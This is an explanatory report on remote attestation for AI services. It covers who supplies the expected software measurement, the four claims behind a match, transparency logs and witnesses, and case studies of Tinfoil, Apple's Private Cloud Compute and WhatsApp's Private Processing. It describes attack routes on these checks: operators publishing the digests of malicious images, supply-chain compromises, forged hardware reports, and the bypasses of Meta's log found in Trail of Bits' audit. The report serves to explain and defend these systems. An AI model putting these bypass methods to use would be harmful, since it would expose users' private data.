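# Who vouches for the code behind an AI service: the operator's own hashes, independent rebuilders, auditors and joint signers

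## What attestation measures and who supplies the expected value

Remote attestation lets a computer prove to someone elsewhere which software it loaded when it started. Companies that host AI models and agents offer it to customers who have to send private data to machines they cannot inspect. The processor in such a machine computes a short fingerprint of the software and signs it with a key that only genuine chips have. The customer's software then compares this fingerprint with an expected one. A person or an organisation has to supply the expected fingerprint, and often it is the company that runs the service.

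The fingerprint is a digest, the output of a cryptographic hash function, which turns an input of any size into a short string of fixed length. The same input always gives the same digest, and nobody has a practical way to find two inputs with the same digest. AMD's server processors use SHA-384, which produces 384-bit digests. A digest therefore identifies one exact sequence of bytes, but it does not describe what those bytes do when a machine runs them.

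### A booking agent that needs a passport number

Suppose a company runs a booking agent, an AI system that searches for flights, fills in forms and pays. The company rents a server from a cloud provider and installs an operating system, an inference engine (the program that runs the language model), the agent's scaffold (the code through which the model uses tools and websites) and the prompts that instruct the model. To book an international flight, the agent needs the customer's passport number. The client, a program on the customer's computer, releases the number only after checking what the server is running.

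Both the cloud provider, which controls the physical machine, and the booking company could misuse the passport number. The booking company is the *operator*, the party that runs the service. It could gain from running different code than it claims, such as a version that keeps a copy of every passport number. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, distinguishes the data owner, the model owner and the provider of the machines. According to the paper, if the data owner cannot check the workload, the processing may still be confidential, but the data owner has to trust the model owner as well as the provider. In the booking example, the operator takes the model owner's place.

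A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is an area of a machine that the hardware isolates so that even the machine's owner, here the cloud provider, should be unable to read or alter its memory. A TEE that holds a whole virtual machine is called a *confidential virtual machine* (CVM), and this is the usual kind of TEE for AI serving code. AMD sells the technology as SEV-SNP and Intel as TDX. The cloud provider controls the hypervisor, the program that divides one physical server among several virtual ones. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains that AMD's memory controller encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never holds. The hardware also detects attempts to swap pages of memory or replay old ones.

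None of this restrains the operator, who chose the software inside the CVM. Against the operator the customer has only the fingerprint.

### From loaded pages to a signed report

The technical name of the fingerprint is the *measurement*: the digest that the hardware computes over the code and data loaded at start. On AMD's chips a small separate processor builds it up page by page while the virtual machine is loading. For each page of memory it hashes the previous digest together with a digest of the page's contents, the address of the page, its type and its access permissions:

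$$D_i = \text{SHA-384}(D_{i-1},\ \text{SHA-384}(page_i),\ address_i,\ type_i,\ permissions_i)$$

The last $D_i$ is the measurement. Each step includes the result of the previous one, so changing a single measured byte or loading the same pages in a different order changes the final value. The chip leaves out the contents of a few pages. One of them holds new random keys for each virtual machine, which would otherwise make the measurement different every time the same image started.

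According to Asad and colleagues, the measurement in a typical launch covers the firmware, the Linux kernel, a small initial file system, the kernel's command line and the processor's starting state. It does not cover anything loaded after boot, such as a disk the kernel mounts or code it downloads. If the booking company keeps its AI agent's scaffold and prompts on an ordinary disk, it can therefore rewrite both without changing the measurement.

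Operators close this gap with a chain of checks. The measured kernel takes a digest of the disk's contents, and a Linux component, dm-verity, checks each block of the disk against it. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) describes a variant for containers, the packages in which companies commonly ship server software. The host puts the digest of a policy into a field of the hardware's report. The policy lists the digests of the permitted containers, and a measured program inside the CVM blocks any others from starting. The inference server can similarly compute a digest of the model weights and add it to the evidence. The customer can rely on that digest only to the extent that the server's own code is in the measurement and the customer has reason to trust that code.

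Designs for AI agents differ in how far they extend the chain. *Omega*, the system in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025), measures the orchestrator, the agent's code, the language models and their adapters as it loads them, and compares the results with reference values stored in its own monitor program. The narrower scheme in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) has the hardware measure a guardrail program at start. The developer loads the agent later, so the launch measurement identifies the guardrail but does not identify the agent. In the booking example, one measurement, *m*, covers the complete chain of operating system, engine, scaffold and prompts.

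The CVM can now request an attestation report from the chip, a file of about one kilobyte. It contains the measurement, the versions of the chip's firmware, some security settings and 64 bytes that the software in the CVM can set to any value. The chip signs all of this with a key derived from secrets that AMD fused into the silicon at the factory. AMD publishes certificates that link this key to AMD's root key.

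The booking client sends the CVM a new random number, called a *nonce*. The CVM hashes the nonce together with its own public encryption key, places the result in the report's 64 free bytes and returns the signed report. The client checks AMD's certificates against a copy of the root key that it already holds, and then checks the signature. It also checks that debugging is off, that the firmware is recent enough and that the 64 bytes match the nonce and the key. Checking the nonce rules out an old report, while checking the key stops the operator from forwarding a genuine report from an uncompromised machine and reading the customer's messages on another one.

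Finally, the client compares *m* with the *reference value*, the digest it expects. If they match, the client encrypts the passport number with the key in the report and sends it.

### Who answers for the chip and who for the digest

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the technical standards of the internet, has a vocabulary for the parties to such an exchange. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues (2023), in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, also known as RFC 9334, define these roles among others:

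| Role | Task | In the booking example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attester | Produces evidence about its own state | The CVM and its chip |
| Verifier | Appraises the evidence | The customer's client |
| Relying party | Decides what to do with the result | The customer, through the same client |
| Endorser | Vouches that the attester can measure and sign properly | AMD |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the values to compare with the evidence | The operator, unless somebody else steps in |

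The roles in the last two rows are easy to confuse, and the RFC describes both as typically a manufacturer's. That description fits a laptop maker that also writes the firmware, but it fits an AI service badly. AMD can certify that a key belongs to a genuine chip and that the chip measures what it loads, but it has never seen the booking agent and can't say whether *m* is a good value. Imamura therefore makes the hardware vendor the endorser and the software vendor the reference value provider.

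Birkholz and colleagues allow one entity to hold several roles, and they do not require the provider of reference values to be independent of the party being examined. They say little about how a provider should arrive at its values. A later draft in the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* adds detail on reference values and endorsements because these were outside the working group's charter when it developed the RFC.

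*Remote Attestation* documents an encrypted hosting product from the AI company Cohere. When the product runs on AMD hardware, the verifier is a proxy program on the customer's side, which sends a fresh nonce and checks the evidence against AMD's certificates. NVIDIA vouches for the graphics processor and supplies signed reference values for its firmware and driver. Cohere writes the serving software and also publishes the policies that supply its expected measurements. On Intel hardware, an Intel service appraises the evidence instead of the proxy, but it still applies a policy from Cohere's releases. So using an outside verifier does not guarantee that the reference values also come from outside. Cohere concedes that the attested code "still has to be trustworthy" and points customers to its open source code, which they can rebuild themselves.

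A client may accept any digest on a list instead of a single one, which is convenient when an operator runs several versions at once. AMD's chips also let the software's owner sign the expected digest before launch. The chip completes the launch only if the actual measurement matches, and then includes a digest of the owner's signing key in its reports. A client can then accept every image launched under that key without knowing any measurement in advance. This lightens the verifier's burden, as Asad and colleagues say, but it makes the client's decision depend entirely on who holds the key. If the booking company holds it, the client will accept whatever the booking company signs.

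In all these arrangements, the client accepts a reference value on the word of a *voucher*, meaning a party or its signed statement.

### The four claims behind a match

The customer wants to know that the machine will handle the passport number as promised. To conclude this from a matching digest, the customer has to rely on four separate claims. Let *B* be the software image, *S* the source code, and *P* the promised property, for instance that the agent sends passport numbers to the airline and stores no copy.

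1. The machine runs code with measurement *m*.
2. The measurement belongs to image *B*: *m* = *H*(*B*).
3. The image comes from source *S*: *B* = build(*S*, settings).
4. *S* has property *P*.

*H* stands for the whole launch calculation, including its pages, addresses and permissions, so an ordinary hash of the image file will not give *m*. Anyone who has the image can still compute *m*. Asad and colleagues mention a tool, sev-snp-measure, that computes the expected value from the firmware, kernel, initial file system, command line and number of virtual processors. The settings in claim 3 are the compiler, libraries and options used in the build. A different compiler version may turn the same source into a different image.

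The hardware establishes only claim 1. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards for AI agents, states that a TEE "will faithfully execute whatever code it is given". If the operator loads an image with a back door, the chip will measure it correctly and sign the result with a valid signature. The measurement will also match the client's reference value if that value came from the same image.

How much a customer can add to claim 1 without help depends on what the operator has made public. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* starts from a public program, so a valid report lets the verifier conclude that exactly this program ran. The verifier can conclude less when the code is secret. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) says that for agents with proprietary code, attestation alone cannot convince a verifier that the running code has any particular trust property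 unless the owner reveals the code. The verifier learns only that, as Imamura puts it, "something with this digest is running inside the TEE".

Claim 1 holds only if the chip is sound, which is an assumption from here on. This assumption can fail. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built a device for under $1,000 that reads the traffic between processor and memory. They used it to extract Intel attestation keys, forge reports and take signing keys out of a CVM on a recent AMD chip. Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks from what their TEEs promise to stop, so customers depend on whoever houses the machine to prevent them. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) forged reports for AMD's first SEV-SNP generation using software alone.

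Even on sound hardware, the measurement covers only the machine's state at launch. If a hostile website exploits a bug in the booking agent's scaffold an hour later, the chip will keep issuing reports with the same *m*, and every one will be correct. Resistance to hostile input is a property of the source code, so it belongs under claim 4, and anyone who vouches for claim 4 must have checked for it.

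The remaining three claims need different kinds of work, and a voucher supports only the claims that its work bears on. Somebody who downloads the image and computes its measurement supports claim 2. Somebody who builds the published source and gets the same image supports claim 3, even without reading the source. An auditor who reads the source and finds no code that stores passport numbers supports claim 4, but if the operator built the running image from some other source, the customer learns nothing from that audit about the machine that is about to receive the number. A bare statement that *m* is the right value could rest on any of this work or on none. Malte Poll and Paul Meyer warn in *Reproducible builds for confidential computing*, their slides for the open-source conference FOSDEM, that a software vendor everybody trusts can deliver the reference value of a malicious binary.

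## What a match with the operator's own hash proves

If the company in the booking example publishes the reference value itself, how useful a match is to the customer depends on who is trying to cheat.

### The same theft, tried by the host and by the operator

The booking company has built the image *B*, computed its measurement *m* and published *m*. An employee of the cloud provider obtains *B*, adds a few lines that send every passport number to an outside address, and starts a CVM from the altered image *B′*. The chip hashes the pages as they load and produces a different measurement, *m′*. The customer's client finds *m′* in the signed report, compares it with *m* and does not send the passport number.

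The employee can still shut the service down, but he has few ways around this if the hardware is sound. He can't sign a false report himself, and the client would reject a report copied from a machine running the expected code because it checks the nonce and the key.

The booking company's developers could add the same lines to their own source code, build *B′*, compute *m′* with the usual tool and publish *m′* as the new reference value. The chip would then measure *B′* and report *m′*. The client would see that the reported value matches the published one and send the passport number.

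The client tests a single equation, $m_{run} = m_{ref}$. The cloud employee can influence only the left side, while the company sets both sides and can make the equation true for any image it likes. An honest company's image always matches, and so does a cheating company's image:

$$\frac{P(\text{match} \mid \text{honest operator})}{P(\text{match} \mid \text{cheating operator})} = 1$$

A customer who thought the company was 80 percent likely to be honest before the check should therefore still think it 80 percent likely afterward. But if the cloud employee had altered the image, the chance of a match would be practically zero, so a match is close to conclusive evidence that he hasn't altered it.

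The match proves that the running image is the one the operator named. If the image isn't published, claim 2 means only that *m* belongs to whatever image the operator had in mind. The customer learns nothing about that image's source or what it does with passport numbers.

### Whom the check stops

| Who cheats | How | Result of the check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The cloud provider or its staff | Start an altered image | Fails |
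| An intruder in the operator's storage or delivery system | Replaces the finished image on its way to the server | Fails |
| An employee who can start machines but cannot publish reference values | Starts a private build | Fails |
| An employee or intruder who can publish reference values | Publishes the digest of an altered image | Passes |
| The supplier of a library or build tool | Slips malicious code in before the build | Passes |
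| The supplier of the firmware | Changes the firmware and its expected digest | Passes if the operator accepts the new digest on trust |
| The operator | Builds a dishonest version and publishes its digest | Passes |

Checking an image against the operator's hash detects only tampering that happened after the operator computed the hash. If somebody tampered earlier with anything used to build the image, the operator unknowingly publishes the hash of the tampered image, and the check passes.

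*Supply Chain Security* (Dai, 2026), written for Tinfoil, a company that hosts AI models in CVMs, describes recent attacks of the earlier kind. In March 2026 attackers got into the repository of trivy-action, a component that many projects run in their automated builds. They committed malicious code and moved the version labels to point to it. Any project that referred to the component by label rather than by hash ran the new code at its next build. Such code can alter source files just before compilation or steal passwords and keys. The attackers probably used this route to steal the key for publishing packages of LiteLLM, a library for calling language models. They then published malicious versions from LiteLLM's official account. An outsider with similar access to a booking company's release system could publish reference values just as the company does.

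Firmware makes it harder to exclude the cloud host. In *Transparency has value*, the blogger deeglaze reports that all the large cloud providers put their own firmware into their customers' CVMs. The chip measures this firmware along with everything else, so the cloud provider has to supply part of the expected value. The provider also has to replace the firmware when somebody finds a security hole. According to deeglaze, customers worry that their machine could restart at any time on different firmware that the provider has signed but never announced, and that verification services might accept it. The booking company excludes its host only if the company, or somebody it trusts, has examined the firmware before publishing *m*.

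### A digest identifies code and leaves its behaviour open

The distinction between identity and behaviour is older than confidential computing. Sadeghi and Stüble's 2004 paper *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms* examined a scheme from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry alliance. In this scheme, a security chip in a personal computer recorded digests of the software that started the machine and signed them for a remote party. In the paper's examples, a consumer owned the machine, and a company, such as a seller of digital content, wanted to check it before delivering anything.

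The scheme relied on a company being able to work out from a valid set of digests whether the machine was trustworthy. Sadeghi and Stüble thought this "very difficult, if not impossible" for platforms as complex as those of their day. They also argued that in nearly all practical cases the company wants to know whether the machine has certain *properties*, and has no interest in its exact configuration. They use "property" to mean an aspect of the machine's behaviour measured against some requirement, such as keeping processes strictly apart or complying with privacy law. Two machines with different software, and so different digests, can share a property.

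They worried mainly about discrimination. A content seller can't analyse every operating system at every patch level, so it would accept a few mainstream configurations and shut out Linux users. They paid little attention to services that lie about their own software, but their argument applies there too. The booking customer cares whether the agent stores passport numbers, and *m* doesn't show that.

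As a remedy, Sadeghi and Stüble proposed that a third party trusted by both sides examine a configuration and sign a certificate that it has a property. In this report's notation, the certificate links *m* directly to *P*, so the customer relies on the third party for claims 2, 3 and 4 together. Sadeghi and Stüble did not specify how the third party should establish *P*. A self-published reference value gives much less assurance than their certificate, because the operator takes the third party's place and often signs *m* without stating any property.

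A small change in code can make an acceptable image unacceptable. Tinfoil's *Attestation architecture* describes a router, a program that runs in a CVM and passes customers' requests to the models. The router also sends billing records to Tinfoil's ordinary servers, with token counts, the model's name, a timestamp and the customer's API key. Tinfoil says these records contain no text from prompts or answers, but only the code that composes them inside the CVM enforces this. A version of the router that added one field for that text would leak it to the ordinary servers, and its measurement would be different but look just as random as the present one. Tinfoil publishes the code, so people can read what goes into a record.

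Imamura distinguishes three situations by what the operator publishes. If the source is open and the build is reproducible, so that the same source always gives the same bytes, the customer can build the program and compute the reference value. If only the finished program is public, the customer can still compute the value from that. If the operator keeps both secret, it gives out only digests, and the customer has to place "full trust in the reference value provider" for everything else. Imamura traces the problem to Sadeghi and Stüble and summarizes their point, in his own words, as a digest being "just an identifier".

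Imamura therefore treats the developer as an adversary who may supply forged or stale reference values. A stale value can do harm even when it matches the running code. Suppose an old version of the booking agent has a bug that lets a specially written web page extract the customer's data. The company could keep running that version, keep publishing its genuine digest and exploit the bug from outside. Imamura proposes automated audits of code that stays secret, which aim to replace the developer's word with evidence.

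### The website, the client and the build service

The simplest place for an operator to publish its own reference values is its website. The company can replace *m* there at any moment, or show *m* to one visitor and *m′* to another, and neither leaves a trace if nobody keeps copies. The website may also sit on a rented server, and an intruder who controls the page and the image can change them together.

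The company can build the digest into the client instead. Everyone who installs the same release then has the same digest, and old releases stay on customers' disks, where somebody can compare them later. But every new image requires a new client. Operators can avoid this by giving the client a rule rather than a fixed digest. Cohere's customer-side proxy, for example, downloads new policies from a public repository and installs any release whose signature ties it to that repository's release workflow. Cohere calls this check independent because it runs on the customer's machine, but Cohere also supplies the proxy.

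A company that writes the client can also cheat without publishing a false digest, by shipping an update that skips the comparison. The problem is most acute in a web browser, which normally loads a page's program from the operator's site, so the operator can change the checking code as easily as the digest. Tinfoil's chat service carries out its whole verification in the browser, which Tinfoil (2025) presents as a way to avoid trusting an outside auditor. Tinfoil's *Publish, Audit, Attest* (2025) names the client-side verifier as the first link that users have to trust. The company publishes the verifier's code so that a large customer can compile its own copy.

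For the digest itself, Tinfoil relies on an outside build service and a public log. Tinfoil describes a process with four main steps:

1. Tinfoil writes a configuration file that fixes the firmware, the CVM image and the model weights by their hashes, and puts it in a public repository on the code-hosting site GitHub. The kernel's command line contains a hash of this file, so the chip's measurement covers it.
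2. When Tinfoil tags a new release, GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for automated builds, builds the image and computes the measurement that the chip should report.
3. The build job signs the result through Sigstore, a signing service for software. Sigstore issues a certificate in the name of the GitHub workflow, and the signed entry goes into its *transparency log*, a public record designed so that people can detect later removal or alteration.
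4. The client fetches the signed entry and compares the measurement in it with the one in the chip's report.

The log entry also records the repository, the exact version of the source code and the build tools. If the booking company used this process, its developers could no longer build *B′* on an office computer and pass it off as the product of the clean public source. They would have to put the extra lines in the public repository or in something that the build downloads. This supports claim 3, provided that GitHub can be trusted. It doesn't support claim 4, because neither the build service nor the client checks what the source code does.

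Tinfoil correctly writes that the process makes it impossible to change the code without also changing the expected measurements, but a cheating operator would change both, and the client would accept the new pair. Tinfoil's router applies a similar rule to the machines behind it. It takes the expected measurement from the latest release in a model's repository, so it accepts a new release without any customer agreeing to it. A cheating operator would still leave a public record, which could expose the change if somebody reads it.

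Tinfoil's *Understanding Verifiability* calls the Sigstore check an "auditable proof" that the running binary matches the published source. That is too strong as long as the customer has to trust GitHub's account of how the binary was compiled. Tinfoil was more careful in a January 2025 post, which listed GitHub, Sigstore and the Go compiler among the things its users still had to trust. It also said it was working on reproducible builds, which would let outsiders repeat the compilation, and it kept that passage when it updated the post in September. In December 2025 Tinfoil still counted GitHub Actions among the parties it relied on.

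By late November 2026 Tinfoil had changed its claim. It now calls its CVM image "byte-for-byte reproducible" and points readers to instructions for rebuilding it. This is the company's own statement, and *Attestation architecture* names no outsider who has repeated the build. In May 2026 Dai promised a second article on how Tinfoil builds its CVM images, but it was not among the posts that Tinfoil listed in late November. The list did include an October post on replacing a million lines of general-purpose firmware with 300 lines of assembly code, which should leave much less for an outsider to read. The client still accepts the value that GitHub's build job signed, whether or not anybody has rebuilt the image.

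### The case for publishing one's own digest

A customer may reasonably trust the booking company but worry about its cloud provider, and the company's self-published digest gives this customer most of the protection they need. It doesn't protect customers from a dishonest operator, who passes the check every time, so Poll and Meyer have a point in subtitling their FOSDEM slides on reproducible builds "Why remote attestation is worthless without it". The digest also protects the company from some of its own staff. Dai reports that Tinfoil blocks direct changes to its production branches and requires a second login factor from everyone with access to its code. If the booking company has similar rules, an employee who can start servers can't secretly run a private build for customers. Customers benefit if the company follows such rules, though they can't see whether it does.

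A fixed digest also gives some protection against the operator's future conduct. Suppose a customer has had *B* examined and has set the client to accept only *m*. If new owners buy the booking company next year and want passport numbers, they can publish *m′*, but this client will reject it. The protection lasts until the customer accepts an update, and a company that releases security fixes every few weeks will soon ask for one.

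Publishing a hash also makes the operator more accountable, because it commits the operator to a claim that outsiders can test. A privacy policy is hard to test from outside, and a promise such as "We handle your documents responsibly" is so vague that hardly any single fact could refute it. Many professionals assume that companies fall short of their policies. Tinfoil cites a 2024 survey by the privacy organisation noyb in which 74 percent of more than 1,000 data protection professionals expected inspectors to find relevant violations at an average company. If an operator instead states "Our service runs the image with measurement *m*", one valid report with another measurement from a machine serving customers is enough to show that the statement is false.

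The digest also ties the company to one exact image, even if it keeps that image secret. If a court orders the company to hand over the software it ran in March, the company can't substitute a cleaned-up version, because that version's measurement would differ. If a former employee leaks the image, anyone can compute its measurement and compare it with the reports from that month. These checks work only if customers save the signed reports and dated copies of the published value at the time, since the company can later edit its website and delete the image.

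## How public logs and published images expose a bad release

A transparency log keeps a lasting record of an operator's published digests, so customers no longer have to save their own copies. Before the booking company uses a new image, it submits the image's measurement to the log's keeper, who adds it to a public list. The customer's client won't send anything to a machine whose measurement isn't on the list. The company can still run an image that steals passport numbers, but it must first put that image's measurement, *m′*, on the public list.

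Web browsers have worked in a similar way for years. An organisation called a certificate authority issues certificates vouching that an encryption key belongs to a particular website, and a dishonest or hacked authority could secretly vouch for a false key. Under Certificate Transparency, the browser checks for proof that the certificate is in a public log. The podcast Security Cryptography Whatever counts this among the biggest successful uses of such logs.

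### Entries, roots and proofs

If the log were an ordinary list, its keeper could edit it. Most designs therefore use a *Merkle tree*, in which the keeper hashes the entries together in pairs until a single hash remains. Suppose the booking company has logged the measurements of four releases, $m_1$ to $m_4$, and let *h* be an ordinary hash function such as SHA-256. The keeper computes:

$$a = h(m_1),\quad b = h(m_2),\quad c = h(m_3),\quad d = h(m_4)$$

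$$p = h(a, b),\quad q = h(c, d),\quad R_4 = h(p, q)$$

The last value, $R_4$, is the *root*, and changing any entry changes it. The keeper signs the root together with the time and the number of entries. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, describes the same construction for a log of WhatsApp users' encryption keys, and calls each new version of the tree an *epoch*.

Suppose a machine reports $m_3$, and the client wants to check that $m_3$ is in the log. The client needs only the two hashes *d* and *p*, not the whole list. It computes *c* from $m_3$, then *q* from *c* and *d*, then the root from *p* and *q*. If the result equals the signed root, $m_3$ is in the tree, because nobody has a practical way to find other values that lead to the same root. The hashes *d* and *p* are called a *proof of inclusion*. For a log with a million entries, the proof contains about 20 hashes.

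A *proof of consistency* shows that the log has only grown. Suppose the company logs two more releases, $m_5$ and $m_6$. The keeper hashes them into $s = h(h(m_5), h(m_6))$ and computes a new root, $R_6 = h(R_4, s)$. Anyone who saved $R_4$ needs only $s$ to check that the new root contains the old one. If the keeper had since removed or replaced $m_2$, the first four entries would no longer hash to $R_4$, and the keeper could not find an $s$ that makes the equation true.

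With a log, the booking client works as follows:

1. It checks the chip's signature, the nonce and the key as before, and takes the measurement from the report.
2. It checks the log keeper's signature on a root, using a public key that came with the client.
3. It recomputes the root from the measurement and the proof of inclusion.
4. If any check fails, it sends nothing.

The server can send the proof with the attestation report. The client then doesn't need to contact the log, so the log's keeper doesn't learn who uses the service.

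### One keeper with two histories

Both kinds of proof concern a single tree, and a dishonest keeper can maintain two. Suppose the booking company has persuaded the keeper to help it rob one customer. The keeper builds two trees with the same first three entries and a different fourth:

```
   Shown to researchers          Shown to one customer

            R                             R′
          /   \                         /   \
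         p     q                       p     q′
        / \   / \                     / \   / \
       a   b c   d                   a   b c   d′
                 |                             |
                 m                             m′
```

The customer's client gets *m′* from the machine, a valid proof that *m′* is in the right-hand tree, and a root *R′* with the keeper's genuine signature. Researchers who download the left-hand tree find nothing wrong. Both trees are also valid extensions of the earlier three-entry log. The customer and a researcher would discover the fraud if they compared roots, but people who don't know each other rarely do that.

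The keeper can't quietly merge the two histories afterwards, because no consistency proof connects *R′* to any later root of the public tree. The keeper therefore has to keep serving this customer the private version for as long as her client stores *R′*.

A *witness* compares the log's roots on everyone's behalf. It stores the last root it signed and signs a new one only after checking a proof that the two are consistent. The client requires the witness's signature as well as the keeper's. A witness that has already signed *R* for a log of four entries will not sign *R′*, so the keeper can't get the customer's client to accept the private tree unless the witness colludes. A client can require signatures from several witnesses, so that more of them would have to collude. Witnessing takes few resources because a witness handles only hashes and never needs to see the software.

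### A log does not judge the code

Nobody in this arrangement reads any code. The keeper accepts *m′* as readily as *m*, and the witness checks only that the list has grown properly. An entry proves that somebody submitted this measurement by a certain time and that everyone sees the same submission, but it does not support claims 2, 3 or 4.

A cheating company therefore still passes the client's check, but it can't withdraw *m′* from the record or pretend it gave the digest to only one customer by mistake. The record also helps an honest company. If an intruder steals the booking company's publishing credentials and logs their own image, the company can find an entry it didn't make.

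A new digest in the log shows outsiders only that the company has changed something, so some operators publish the images as well. A researcher who has *B′* can check claim 2 against the log and then search the program for code that stores passport numbers. Published source makes the search easier if the image was built from it.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple has made both the log and the images part of Private Cloud Compute (PCC), the service that handles requests too demanding for the AI models on its phones and computers. In its 2024 announcement, *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promised to put the measurements of all PCC code in an append-only log. A user's device encrypts the key to its request only for servers whose attested measurements match a release in that log. The servers run only code that Apple has signed and can't load more at runtime, which closes the gap that an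 ordinary disk leaves in a launch measurement.

Apple also promised to publish every production image, including the operating system and the applications. The images include the unencrypted bootloader and security processor firmware, which Apple had not published in that form for any earlier platform. MacRumors' *Apple Shares Private Cloud Compute Virtual Research Environment, Provides Bounties for Vulnerabilities* (2024) reported that Apple opened its research materials to everyone in October 2024.

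The main tool is a virtual research environment, which runs the PCC server software on a Mac with an Apple chip and at least 16 gigabytes of memory. According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, researchers can use it to list the releases, check the log's consistency and download the matching images. They can also start a release, send it requests and alter the software to see how it behaves. A researcher who suspects that a release keeps prompts could send it a prompt containing an unusual phrase, then look for that phrase after the answer comes back.

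The ordinary programs in the virtual machine are identical to those on a real server, but Apple had to adapt the kernel and the boot process. A researcher could therefore miss a back door that works only on the real hardware, unless she also analyzes the published kernel.

Apple released source code for some components, under a licence that limits its use. One enforces the log check on the user's device. Another filters which log messages may leave a server, since they could leak private data. For most other components, researchers have to analyse the compiled programs, which takes far longer than reading source code.

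Apple pays outside researchers for the flaws they find, with published rewards from $50,000 for an accidental disclosure to $1 million for a remote attack that gives full control over the code running on a server. It offers up to $100,000 for a way to run unattested code. *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple* (Belfiore, 2026) reported in August 2026 that Apple had paid an outside researcher $150,000 for a flaw in PCC.

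Apple can use an image before publishing it. The 2024 announcement sets the deadline for publication at 90 days after the release enters the log, or when "relevant software updates are available", whichever comes sooner. Apple doesn't explain the delay there, but a likely reason is that PCC's operating system shares its foundations with the iPhone's, so attackers could study a patched server image to find a vulnerability that is still unpatched on millions of phones. Until Apple publishes the image, outsiders can see that a new release exists but can't examine it.

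A log is more useful if the operator can't direct one person's requests to a particular server. Apple routes PCC requests through an outside company's relay, which hides the user's IP address, and the device leaves identifying details out of the information Apple uses to choose servers. Someone at Apple who wanted one person's data would have to run the bad release on many servers and wait for that person's request to reach one of them, which gives outsiders more chances to notice.

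Apple extended PCC to Google's data centres on 8 June 2026, as MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026) reported. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes the new machines, which have Intel processors with TDX, NVIDIA graphics processors and a Google security chip. Apple keeps control of the software, and its devices accept only releases that Apple has approved. Apple has also added an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the fleet.

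The move changes who vouches for claim 1. In its own data centres, Apple designs the chip, the server software and the phone that checks them. If Apple built a chip that signed false measurements, nobody would discover it from the log or the images. On Google's machines, attestation from at least two independent vendors must cover any component that could leak user data if compromised, so one dishonest chip maker could not get false measurements accepted on its own.

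In its June announcement, Apple repeats the promise to publish all binaries and offers researchers access to live servers in a research mode through the bounty programme. It gives no deadline for publication, so it is unclear whether the 90-day limit applies to Google's machines. Apple also wrote that the full protections would arrive gradually during a summer preview.

### WhatsApp's Private Processing

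Meta's Private Processing offers AI features for WhatsApp messages, such as summaries of unread chats, and Meta promises that it can't read the messages. Cloudflare keeps the log for this service instead of Meta. Meta submits the measurement of each new image to Cloudflare and gets back a signed proof. The WhatsApp app requires this proof from the first server it connects to, and that server checks the proofs of the machines behind it. Cloudflare's logs also contain hashes of the prompts that instruct the model, according to NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025).

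Meta hired the security company Trail of Bits to examine the system before launch. Its report, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), describes several ways to bypass the log without altering it.

The most serious flaw involved test logs. Cloudflare kept several logs for Meta, and each proof had a field, the *namespace*, that identified the log it came from. WhatsApp's app and Meta's servers ignored this field. A Meta engineer could therefore have entered the measurement of a malicious image in a test log that nobody monitored, obtained a genuine signature and sent users' requests to the malicious machine. Researchers watching the production log would have seen nothing unusual.

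Meta fixed this by giving the app a list of trusted namespaces. Hess and colleagues also wanted Meta to let the app name the type of server it expected, since a request could still reach a trusted server of the wrong type. The app now accepts proofs for the machine's image only from the front-end server's own namespace, according to the October 2026 version of Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025).

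The proofs also never expired. If researchers found a vulnerability in an old image and Meta fixed it, a malicious engineer could start the old image again and present its old proof. This is the stale reference value that Imamura worries about, and logging doesn't prevent it because the old entry is genuine. Since the expiry problem was fixed, proofs for CVM images expire after three weeks. Hess and colleagues had suggested 24 hours as a long-term goal.

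Three weeks is a long time to leave a known vulnerability open, and the October 2026 white paper describes a faster remedy. Meta publishes a list of withdrawn items every three hours, and the app rejects anything on it. Each signed copy of the list is valid for 24 hours, so an engineer who holds back the newest one can delay a rejection by at most about a day. But Meta writes the list, so it doesn't help if Meta chooses not to withdraw a bad image.

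Expiry dates also require a clock that the attacker can't turn back. Meta's CVMs get the time from an authenticated network source when they start, then keep time using a timer in the AMD chip that the host can't influence.

Another fault involved material that Meta keeps private, including model weights and prompts. The CVM was supposed to check each item against its proof before starting the main service. When the auditors altered one item so that it no longer matched, the check failed with an error, but the main service started anyway because a dependency between two startup jobs was missing. Users had no way to notice. After Meta's repair, a failed check prevents the service from starting.

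### If Meta and Cloudflare worked together

The auditors' remaining objection was to the log itself. Cloudflare stored a signed, timestamped digest for each epoch, but nothing tied one epoch to the next. Cloudflare could show one digest to someone following the log at the time and a different digest for the same epoch to someone who arrived later. The two would have to compare every epoch to discover this. Hess and colleagues concluded that Meta and Cloudflare together could in effect rewrite the log's history, even if both had been honest until then.

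They proposed to include the previous digest in each new one. If $D_X$ is the log's digest at epoch *X* and $T_{X+1}$ is the next entry, the new digest would be:

$$D_{X+1} = \text{SHA-256}(D_X,\ T_{X+1})$$

Two people who agree on the latest digest also agree on everything before it. Cloudflare could still keep separate chains for two audiences, but a single comparison of their latest digests would expose this. Hess and colleagues recommended a Merkle tree for the longer term, which makes such checks efficient.

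Meta replied that an attacker would need the cooperation of two companies, and that future versions would let people verify log entries cryptographically without trusting any third party. Meta is right that neither company's staff could carry out the attack alone. A Cloudflare employee who signs a false measurement still needs a machine at Meta to run the image, and a Meta engineer can't produce Cloudflare's signature. The auditors had agreed to leave collusion out of the review and gave the issue their lowest rating, "informational". The issue was still unresolved when they checked Meta's fixes in spring 2025.

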